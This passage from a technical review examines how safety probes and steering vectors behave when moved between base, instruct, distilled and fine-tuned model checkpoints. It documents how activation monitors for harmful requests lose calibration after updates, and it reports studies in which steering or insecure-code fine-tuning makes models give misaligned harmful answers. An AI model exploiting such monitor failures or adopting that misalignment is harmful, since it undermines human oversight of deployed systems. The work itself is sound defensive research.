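The angle between safety directions did not predict the change in AUC. On XSTest, the two instruct models with rotations of about 17 degrees gained 0.027 and 0.006. The four distilled models, with rotations of 30 to 35 degrees, changed by −0.011 to +0.010.

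Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way as the safety direction, but from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". After distillation, the safety direction had rotated by about as much as most of these controls, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

To judge how much damage a rotation should do, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a class separation d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of their spread. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, then

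AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose the activations of each class form a round cloud. Projecting the clouds onto a direction at an angle θ to the line between their centres shrinks the distance between the centres by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged. The transferred probe should therefore keep a share cos θ of the separation that the tuned model's own probe achieves.

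The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying this by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886. Even a 35-degree rotation should therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.04. The transferred probe did slightly better than predicted, with an AUC of 0.897.

Across the four distilled models, the probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that this is because some of the rotation was in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, which do not affect the score.

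The base probe can keep a share above cos θ when the safety direction rotates toward a noisy coordinate. Suppose the class averages in the base model differ by (2, 0), the spread is 1 in each coordinate, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. If tuning changes the difference to (2, 1.4), the safety direction has rotated by 35 degrees, but the base probe still has a separation of 2. A new probe could use both coordinates and reach 2.44, so the base probe keeps 82%, which equals cos θ. If the spread along the second coordinate is 3 instead, that coordinate is too noisy to help much, so the new probe reaches only 2.05 and the base probe keeps 97%.

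The evidence for this pattern is weak. The intervals for single models are as wide as ±0.19, and the p-value of 0.035 for distillation comes from four numbers. After instruction tuning, the differences from cos θ had mixed signs. The calculation does show that a large angle is compatible with a small loss in AUC.

### How the choice of coordinates changes the angle

The angles in the table come from activations that Tsatsos first divided by the base model's standard deviation for each coordinate. With this scaling, the cosine between the base and distilled safety directions in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family was 0.820, with an interval of ±0.007 over the eight runs. Without it, the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the same runs, which correspond to rotations of 51 and 8 degrees for the same two models.

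Tsatsos attributes the instability to the few coordinates with very large values. Suppose the ordinary coordinates of both safety directions have a combined length of 1 and a cosine of 0.82, and one outlier coordinate adds a to the base model's direction and b to the tuned model's. The overall cosine is

(0.82 + ab) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

The cosine is 0.98 if a and b are both 3, and 0.65 if a is 1 and b is 0.1. Leaving out a different group of prompts can change the averages in such a coordinate enough to move the cosine from one of these values towards the other.

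Two details of the set-up may have added to the spread. XSTest prompts are short, so for some of them the average over the last eight tokens probably includes the first token, where massive activations usually occur. One of the eight Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs used the model's last layer, where the recorded activation comes after the final RMSNorm.

The cosines were also higher on average in every family before scaling (0.875 to 0.976) than after (0.818 to 0.861). From raw activations alone, a researcher would have concluded that distillation barely changed the safety direction of Qwen2.5-32B (0.976), but the rotation measured after scaling was about 30 degrees.

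The same comparison is also a test of scale drift, although Tsatsos does not present it as one. If distillation had only scaled each coordinate by its own factor, dividing each model's activations by their per-coordinate standard deviations would have undone the change and raised the cosine to 1. The cosine rose only from 0.820 to 0.825 in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, and by at most 0.008 in the others. Uniform scaling and mean shifts do not change the safety direction, so none of these three changes explains the rotation of 30 to 35 degrees.

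### Checkpoints that barely changed

In a preliminary run, reinforcement learning changed the direction of activations much less than distillation did. The run used checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone. On XSTest, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's activations for the same prompt, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

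The run also gives one of the few available upper bounds on norm changes. The average distance between base and tuned activations was 0.6% to 1.8% of the activation's size. Two vectors cannot differ in length by more than the distance between them, so norms changed by less than 2% on average. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because testing a probe on a model that has hardly changed cannot show whether it still works after larger changes. The run's pipeline was also less fully recorded, and one recipe is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

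Later post-training stages had little effect on probes in another family too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at successive training stages of the 7B and 32B Olmo models. The probe directions of the three post-trained checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's. Most of the change in direction therefore happened between the base model and the first post-trained checkpoint.

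### Truthfulness probes in Llama and Mistral

Probes for truthfulness also transferred well. Du and colleagues used their truthfulness direction as the weights of a probe. The statements covered six topics, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other five. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the instruct models' activations, first when trained on the instruct model and then when trained on the base model.

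| Topic | Llama-3.1-8B, own probe | Llama-3.1-8B, base probe | Mistral-7B v0.3, own probe | Mistral-7B v0.3, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 95.90% | 95.82% |
| Spanish words | 95.18% | 98.94% | 84.11% | 88.83% |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 87.93% | 90.23% |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 99.09% | 98.93% |
| Element symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 79.87% | 84.19% |
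| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 76.09% | 76.27% |

On average, the base probe was more accurate than the instruct model's own probe, by 0.6 points in Llama and 1.9 in Mistral. Some of the sets are small, so the 4.32-point gain on element symbols in Mistral amounts to about eight of 186 statements. On a version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning, the base probe's accuracy ranged from 0.37 points below to 2.15 points above that of the model's own probe. The team dropped the equivalent Mistral model because its results were close to chance, so the table covers only tuned models in which a probe worked.

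These results do not rule out scale drift, even though they are accuracies at a fixed threshold. The probe's formula has no offset, so the threshold is zero, and uniformly rescaling the activations does not change which side of zero a score falls on. A large mean shift along the truth direction would have lowered accuracy, unless the team first centred each model's activations, which the formula does not show.

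### Probes that failed after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the clearest failures. Duan trained probes to detect four properties of prompts in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them after the models underwent further LoRA training or quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. Quantization alone did little harm to the probes. After LoRA training, 43% of the probes had lost at least 0.05 AUC, or 54% when the LoRA training ran on a quantized model. In about 14% of cases, the AUC fell below 0.70.

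Uniform scaling or a mean shift cannot cause these losses in AUC. In 42 cases that Duan checked, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still present. The old weights no longer matched the activations because of a rotation, unequal scaling of coordinates, or changes that differed between inputs.

The failure rate depended heavily on which property the probe detected. Quantization accounts for only 16 of the 768 large drops, so after fine-tuning at least 82% of the probes for personal information and at least half of those for harmfulness must have lost 0.05 or more. For probes trained to tell safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, the share was at most 12%. Tsatsos used these prompts, so that study may have succeeded partly because its task was unusually robust.

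Duan's percentages also come from few models. The 720 LoRA cases combine three adapters on each of two models with four properties, six layers and five random subsets of the training data. Losses were much smaller in other LoRA runs. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a median loss of about 0.009 in nine runs on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. They could not determine whether the model, the data, the task or the amount of training caused the difference.

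*NeuroFilter* (2026) applied probes for privacy violations trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version. Accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. The paper suggests that the privacy direction had changed and advises retraining the probes. But accuracy could also have fallen because all the scores shifted, which a new threshold would correct.

### Flag rates on benign prompts

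Tsatsos's probes used a default threshold of zero, where the logistic regression gives a 50% probability of "unsafe". On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts, although their AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042.

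An upward shift in the scores could easily explain the increase. If the benign scores are roughly normal, a shift of about one standard deviation would raise the share above zero from 29% to 68%, the largest rise the two ranges allow. A wider spread alone could not explain the increase, because widening a symmetric distribution around its old average never moves more than half of it past a threshold above that average. Fewer than half of these prompts scored above zero in every base model, but more than half did in at least one distilled model.

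A shift in scores does not have to come from a mean shift in the activations. Written in terms of raw activations, a standardized probe has the score s = u · h − k, where u is the weights divided by the standard deviations and k combines the offset with the base model's means. After uniform scaling by c, the score becomes

cs + (c − 1)k

With k = 10, making activations 10% longer changes a score of −0.5 to 0.45, so the probe flags a prompt that it previously passed. A threshold of zero on standardized activations therefore does not protect against uniform scaling. Rotation can also shift the scores by turning the average activation towards or away from the probe's weights.

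Tsatsos does not test which of these happened. The paper reports no activation norms or average scores for the distilled models, and it never applies the probe with the tuned model's own means in place of the base model's. It also omits the share of toxic prompts flagged after transfer, which should have risen as well if all scores had moved up together. The nearly constant AUC fits a common shift, but the cause of that shift can't be determined from it.

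Thresholds also fail when only the text changes. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the same base model. A researcher who changes the checkpoint and the test set together cannot tell the two effects apart.

### A direct test of fixed thresholds

Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed while changing the model. They trained harmful-request probes on one checkpoint, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later checkpoint. They did this for 16 updates of public models, and tested two of those updates on two sets of prompts. The table shows a selection of the results. The ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

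| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 2.2 | 41.1%, 53.5% | 0.917, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
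| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |

In the first Mistral update, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUC in the 18 comparisons changed by more than 0.006. The move from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, raising the share of harmful prompts the probe missed from about a quarter to almost two thirds. AUC does not reveal either failure or distinguish between them. CKA has a similar limitation. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

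Most of the large increases were in updates from a base model to an instruct model. In those tests, as in Tsatsos's study, the instruct models received raw text without their chat templates. The unusual format may have contributed to the increases. Later post-training steps that kept the same chat format had ratios between 0.78 and 1.06.

Shire and Kim then asked how much of the change in the false-positive rate a shift of the scores could explain. They took the benign prompts' old scores, moved them so that their average matched the new average, and counted how many exceeded the old threshold. They then repeated this with the spread matched as well. Among 120 combinations of update and layer in which the false-positive rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the shift alone came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 32, and matching both average and spread did so in 103. In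 a later set of updates, the counts were 9 and 17 out of 22.

So a mean shift is usually not enough, at least for a threshold that flags 1% of prompts, because such a threshold is very sensitive to spread. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a 20% larger spread raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%. At a threshold that flags 35% of prompts, closer to Tsatsos's, the same increase raises the rate only to about 37%.

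Uniform scaling would change both the average and the spread of the scores, so the result is compatible with scale drift. But rotation and unequal scaling of coordinates can also change both, and the calculation uses only scores. Separating these causes would require comparing activation norms.

In controlled LoRA runs on Mistral-7B v0.1, the direction of the mean shift mattered more than its length. Shire and Kim trained one adapter on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the average benign activation had moved by 29 units in the Alpaca run and 51 in the safety run, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. The cosine between this shift and the probe's direction was −0.001 in the Alpaca run and 0.041 in the safety run. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, but their components along it were about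 −0.04 and 2.1, respectively. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged rose by 4 percentage points after Alpaca training and by 27 after safety training. Each adapter was trained only once, but the example shows that neither the size of a mean shift nor a small cosine is enough to conclude that a threshold is safe.

### Resetting only the threshold

Resetting the threshold corrected the false-positive rate without changing the probe. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them, which requires no new labels. On other benign prompts, the false-positive rate then averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in each of the nine comparisons in the first set.

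Resetting the threshold also showed how much the update had changed detection. In Mistral-7B v0.1, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it. The old threshold had flagged 79.1% after the update, but with a higher false-positive rate. The probe had become slightly worse at separating the highest-scoring benign prompts from harmful ones. The AUC hardly reflected this change, falling by only 0.006. In the other models, detection after the reset was close to its original level or above it.

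AUC understates losses of this kind because it averages over all thresholds. Duan's probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of 0.014 in AUC but 12 points of recall (the share of positive examples they caught) at a false-positive rate of 1%. The recall figure is imprecise because the test sets had at most about 150 negative examples, so 1% of them is only one or two prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast when moving probes between models. At a false-positive rate of 10%, recall on one dataset was 82% for a probe used on its own model and 55% for a transferred one, a larger gap than in AUC.

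Mapping activations back to the original model can restore a probe's ranking without making its old threshold accurate again. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from the updated model's activations to the original ones, which returned the AUC of the personal-information probes to its original level of about 0.86. Shire and Kim tried the same approach and kept the old threshold. When they fitted the map by ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. When they restricted the map to rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13 of them. Ridge regression pulls its predictions towards their average, which may have narrowed the spread of the probe scores.

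*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim, moved probes between checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. Here too, the rankings held, but the threshold no longer gave the intended false positive rate. Resetting it on benign text restored that rate only when the text came from the same population as the prompts used to set the original threshold.

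## Steering experiments across checkpoints

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes a model's activations, so an error in scale alters the model's output. To compare checkpoints, some researchers compute a vector in one checkpoint and add it in another to test whether fine-tuning preserved its effect. Others run a base model and its tuned version on the same text and use the average difference between their activations as the vector. If adding that difference to the base model's activations makes it behave like the tuned model, the difference probably contains part of what fine-tuning changed.

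Both methods require a choice of strength, and a strength that suits one checkpoint can be too weak or too strong for another.

### Fixed coefficients and relative strength

Many researchers scale a steering vector to length 1 and multiply it by a fixed coefficient. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coefficient of −100 at layer 20 of a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and also tests the same vectors on two other models of that size. As calculated earlier, a vector of fixed length turns a longer activation by a smaller angle. If the three models' activations differ in length at that layer, the same coefficient steers them by different amounts.

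*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) points out that scaling vectors to length 1 makes coefficients comparable across vectors. This works within one layer of one model, but it can make a comparison between checkpoints worse. A raw difference of average activations from the tuned model grows with that model's activations, so the steering strength relative to those activations stays the same. Scaling the vector to length 1 removes this correction.

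Comparing two directions within one checkpoint requires vectors of equal length. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, added multiples of a vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against the multiplier. Doubling a vector's length roughly doubles this slope, even though the direction is the same. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deals with this by rescaling all vectors to the same length before comparing methods of extracting them.

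Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat were mostly easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Scaling every slope in one model by the same factor would not change that correlation.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a rule that adjusts the dose for each token:

h′ = h + α|h|v

Here v has length 1, and α is the relative strength, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An α of 0.3 rotates an activation perpendicular to v by 17 degrees, whatever the activation's norm. If tuning multiplies h by c, h′ is also multiplied by c, and the next RMSNorm divides c out. The researchers used this rule because norms vary with depth and between model families, so a single coefficient could have a negligible effect at one layer and an overwhelming effect at another. All three models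 in the study were instruction-tuned, so it did not test the rule on a base model and its tuned version. The same reasoning still applies to any two checkpoints with different norms.

The rule also evens out the dose across tokens, which may matter more in base models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B generated text, the standard deviation of its activation norms was 12.5% of the mean in the instruct version and 89.6% in the base version. A fixed coefficient would therefore give the base model a much less even dose than the instruct model, even if their average norms were equal.

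*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a simpler rule, setting the strength as a multiple of one average norm for each model and layer. This corrects for differences in norm between checkpoints but not between tokens, and a single token can distort the average. In the Llama-3.2-3B example above, the first token raised the mean norm of a 20-token prompt from 42 to 70. A strength based on that mean would be two thirds too high for the other tokens.

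Relative strength can also mislead, because a few outlier coordinates can make up most of the norm. Suppose an activation has 4,095 ordinary coordinates with a typical size of 1, and one large coordinate that is 100 in one checkpoint and 1,000 in another. The norm is about 119 in the first checkpoint and about 1,002 in the second. With α at 0.1, the added vector has a length of about 12 in the first and 100 in the second, and in both it turns the whole activation by about 6 degrees. But the ordinary coordinates have a combined length of only 64, so a steering vector that lies in those coordinates would be small compared with their existing content in the first checkpoint and larger than it in the second. Researchers could avoid this by excluding outlier coordinates from the norm they use to set steering strength.

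Another solution is to choose the strength separately for each checkpoint. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried five strengths on 200 instructions, then scored the best one on 800 others. This compares checkpoints at their best settings without measuring norms. But with only five strengths, a checkpoint may look hard to steer because its best strength lies outside the range tested. Even a well-chosen strength is a compromise, because the literature reviewed in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that a single strength often works poorly across varied inputs.

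### Changing the norm at a fixed angle

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* describes an experiment that separates the two effects, using seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

For each model and dataset, the researchers computed a steering direction s, of length 1, as a difference of averages. Three quarters of the way through the network, they replaced every activation h with

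y = β|h|(γs + √(1 − γ²) · r)

where r is the direction of the part of h at right angles to s. The number γ is the cosine between the new activation and s, so it fixes the angle. The number β multiplies the original norm. The researchers held γ fixed, set β to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, and measured two outcomes. One was the change in the task score, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. The other was perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, divided by its value without steering.

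| Cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 | Task change in points, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +2.03 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.53 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.65 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +2.34 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The task score depended mainly on the angle. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8 but raised the task score by only 1.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern with larger penalties. Its perplexity ratio at γ = 0.7 fell from 453 to 282 as β rose from 1.0 to 1.2.

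The paper's conclusion that the norm controls stability is true at the strongest settings, but a model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is almost as useless as one whose perplexity has risen 152-fold. At a γ of 0.3, steering had already achieved most of its effect on the task, and raising the norm from 0.9 to 1.2 times its original value lowered the perplexity ratio by only 4%. The same change lowered it by 16% in the 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may be more sensitive to the norm.

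A larger β probably helps by weakening the later updates, which the model computes from an input unlike anything in its training. The next RMSNorm divides β out, so the next sublayer computes the same output for every β. With a larger β, the model adds that output to a longer residual stream vector, so the output has less effect. The paper suggests instead that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept, but β does not change the share of the activation that points along s.

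Comparisons between two checkpoints with different norms should therefore match the angle first. If a vector at right angles to the activations produces a γ of 0.5 in one checkpoint, it produces a γ of only 0.43 in a checkpoint whose activations are 20% longer, and perplexity climbs steeply in this range. Once the angles match, a remaining norm difference of 20% should hardly affect the results at moderate strengths. It may not matter at all if the tuned model's later updates have grown along with its norm. The experiment did not cover this case, because it changed the norm at one layer and left the later weights unchanged.

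### Norm-preserving rotation

Rotation-based methods turn an activation towards the steering direction and keep its norm. One argument for them is that models seem to represent concepts by direction. In the same angle–norm study, probes for truthfulness in base Llama-3.1-8B reached 80.4% accuracy on raw activations and 80.6% on activations rescaled to norm 1, while a probe given only the norm reached 51.5%. Another argument is that later layers were trained to process activations of a certain size.

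Rotation also makes steering strength comparable between checkpoints that differ only by uniform scaling, because a 20-degree rotation changes the direction of their activations by the same amount. In the study, the additive strength needed to reach a given average cosine varied widely between models, and Gemma required a much wider search range. The rotation angle depended much less on the norm.

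But the study found that keeping the norm fixed can be harmful. Rotating an activation to a chosen cosine with the vector gives the same direction as adding enough of the vector to reach that cosine. The only difference is that addition lets the norm grow. For an activation initially at right angles to the vector, the norm grows by 5% at a cosine of 0.3 and 40% at 0.7. At high strengths, addition led to much lower perplexity than rotation and usually better scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

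A second comparison, also between two methods that differ only in norm, complicates this result. Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient gave nearly the same results whether or not the researchers then shrank each activation back to its original norm. A fixed coefficient turns some tokens' activations much less than others, so the norm may matter mainly when steering forces every token to the same extreme cosine.

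*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found less benefit from rotation when steering emotion. The researchers scored how strongly the text expressed a target emotion, from 0 to 100, and counted only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score was 16.5 without steering, 18.1 with rotation in a fixed plane, and 58.6 when they added an ordinary difference of averages at a relative strength. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed a similar gap. Rotation was only a baseline in this study, and a different implementation might do better. But relative strength corrects for uniform scaling as well as rotation does, so researchers don't need rotation to make doses comparable.

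### Vectors moved between checkpoints

In an early test of transfer, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computed steering vectors in the 7-billion-parameter base model and added them to the chat model. The effect transferred well, especially between layers 10 and 15. The cosine similarity between the base model's vectors and the chat model's own vectors fell with depth, apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15. Transfer was strong where the directions agreed, which suggests that direction mattered. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it can't show whether they were added at the right strength.

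In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one steering vector per layer. They then transferred the vectors between related checkpoints in both directions. In the table, 0 means the recipient's accuracy without vectors and 1 means its accuracy with its own vectors.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
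|---|---|---|---|
| from base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| from instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| from base to maths model | 0.36 | 0.32 | no maths model |
| from maths model to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no maths model |
| from instruct to maths model | 0.21 | 0.05 | no maths model |
| from maths model to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no maths model |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relevant directions. Most of the transferred vectors helped, but in all three families, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruct model than the instruct model's vectors worked in the base model.

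Scale could contribute to this asymmetry. Training fits both the direction and the length of a steering vector to the model used for training. If the instruct model had longer activations, the base model's vectors would be too weak for it, and the instruct model's vectors would be too strong for the base model. The table doesn't include the norms needed to check this. The scores are also ratios, so they become unstable when the recipient model gains little from its own vectors.

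Positive transfer does not require shared reasoning directions either. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer worked mainly by making "To" a more likely first word. Appending "To" to each prompt recovered about three quarters of that vector's gain. A vector that makes a good first word more likely could help several related checkpoints even if their internal directions for mathematics differed.

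Some researchers convert a steering vector before applying it to another model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* describes a learned map from a smaller model's activations to a larger one's, which turns a steering vector v into Av + p. A similar map fitted between a base model and its tuned version could correct for both scaling and rotation. But if v is a difference between two activations, p should cancel, because (Ax + p) − (Ay + p) = A(x − y). Keeping p adds the average offset between the two models to the steering vector, and that offset may be unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

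### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

The second use of steering starts from the difference between two checkpoints. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The team ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and through the checkpoint from before its narrow training. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five token positions.

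They interpreted these differences using Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a short prompt and reads off the tokens the model predicts. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. They also added the difference to the tuned model, which then wrote text resembling its training data in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but didn't see the results.

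Instead of using one strength for all models, the team searched for the largest factor for each steering vector at which another language model still rated the output coherent. They also calibrated the scale for Patchscope. The results therefore depend little on the size of the difference and are mostly evidence about its direction.

Uniform scaling can't explain the traces. If fine-tuning only multiplied each activation by c, the average difference would be c − 1 times the average activation, so it would point along the same line. There is no reason to expect an average over random web texts to favour words about baking. The team used the average activations of both models as baselines for this comparison.

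These traces seem specific to narrow training. Broad chat tuning left few or none, and adding unrelated text during narrow fine-tuning substantially reduced them, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as narrow training data. A model trained on one topic is therefore a poor guide to how a chat model's activations differ from those of its base model.

### Tuned behaviour recreated in the starting model

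Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, instead added the difference to the starting model. They fine-tuned six models, several of them already instruction-tuned, on insecure code. Earlier work had shown that this training can make a model give misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, even if it still refuses direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues averaged the activation differences over 6,000 coding prompts, without the replies, and added three times the average to the starting model at two to four consecutive layers.

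On one safety test, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers 0% of the time before fine-tuning, 19.8% after it and 23.3% with steering alone. Steering also gave higher rates than fine-tuning in the other five models. The average difference can therefore reproduce at least part of the tuned behaviour.

The doses of steering and fine-tuning are not equal, so the comparison does not show that steering is inherently more harmful. A difference measured at one layer already includes the change carried forward from earlier layers. If the differences at four neighbouring layers are similar, adding three times each of them moves the residual stream by roughly twelve times the average change that fine-tuning caused. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model received vectors at only two layers, so the same coefficient of 3 gave a dose closer to six times the change.

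Steering strength also had a large effect within one model. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, with vectors at the first 16 layers, the rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a coefficient of 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The rate fell at high strengths because fewer answers were coherent, not because the model returned to safe behaviour. At 5, only four of 313 answers were coherent.

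### Size and direction of the difference

Testing whether size or direction causes an effect requires vectors of equal length that point in different directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports such a test, using vectors that encoded simple word tasks and were much longer than the models' natural activation changes. Direction clearly mattered in Llama, where the correct vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, while four other vectors of the same length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, several directions worked about equally well at that size. The correct vector scored 0.54, three vectors with related structure scored 0.61 to 0.67, and a random one scored 0.18.

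Cao and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they projected their vectors onto a small number of directions and restored the original length. The rate of coherent harmful answers was 0% with one direction and 13.4% with ten. The length was the same each time, so length alone does not produce the behaviour. The 0% result is hard to interpret, though, because incoherent answers also count as zero.

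Their other control is weaker because they did not match the lengths of the vectors. They computed an average difference vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code and added it at the same coefficient as the insecure-code vector, which produced no harmful answers. But if training on secure code changed the activations less, this vector was shorter and steered the model less strongly. Almost all of the steered model's answers were coherent, which is consistent with either weak steering or a harmless direction. The model fine-tuned on secure code itself gave coherent harmful answers to 9.9% of the prompts, so the average difference did not capture whatever caused them.

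A similar problem affects a control in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The paper tested whether the average difference mattered to the tuned model by replacing the model's activation along that direction with the value from the model before narrow training. This made predictions worse on the narrow training data, while doing the same along directions between random pairs of activations had almost no effect in two of the three models. But the two checkpoints differ most along the average difference, so replacing that component also moved the activation furthest. A fairer control would move the activation an equal distance in another direction. The best evidence that the direction matters is that removing the component improved predictions on ordinary text in the same two models, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to do.

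### The missing rescaling experiment

A modest change of scale could alter the outcome of a transfer test. In Wu's experiment, described earlier, the activation norm on maths problems fell to 0.83 of its original value. A fixed steering vector would then be 1.2 times as strong relative to the activations, the same increase as raising its coefficient from 2.5 to 3. In Cao and colleagues' test, that change in coefficient cut the rate of coherent harmful answers from 37.4% to 12.8%. Their vectors acted at 16 layers, which may have made the rate unusually sensitive to the coefficient.

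No published experiment appears to have steered a chat model with a vector from its base model both with and without rescaling the vector to the chat model's activation norm. This comparison would be the most direct test of how much scale drift matters for steering, and it needs only existing models. A researcher could compute a vector in the base model, measure the median activation norm of both models on the same tokens, and steer both over a range of strengths. The chat model would receive the vector at its original length and also multiplied by the ratio of the chat model's norm to the base model's. A vector computed in the chat model and a random vector, both at the rescaled length, would serve as controls.

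If the checkpoints differed only by uniform scaling, plotting the effect against relative strength would make the base and chat curves coincide. If the direction had also changed, the base model's vector would still steer the chat model less effectively than the chat model's own vector at the same relative strength.

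## Shared feature dictionaries for base and chat models

Researchers who use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare a base model with its chat version need each latent to mean the same thing in both models. They can apply one model's SAE to the other, train a single dictionary on both models, or train an SAE on the difference between the models' activations. A change in activation scale affects each method differently.

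### How an SAE responds to a change of scale

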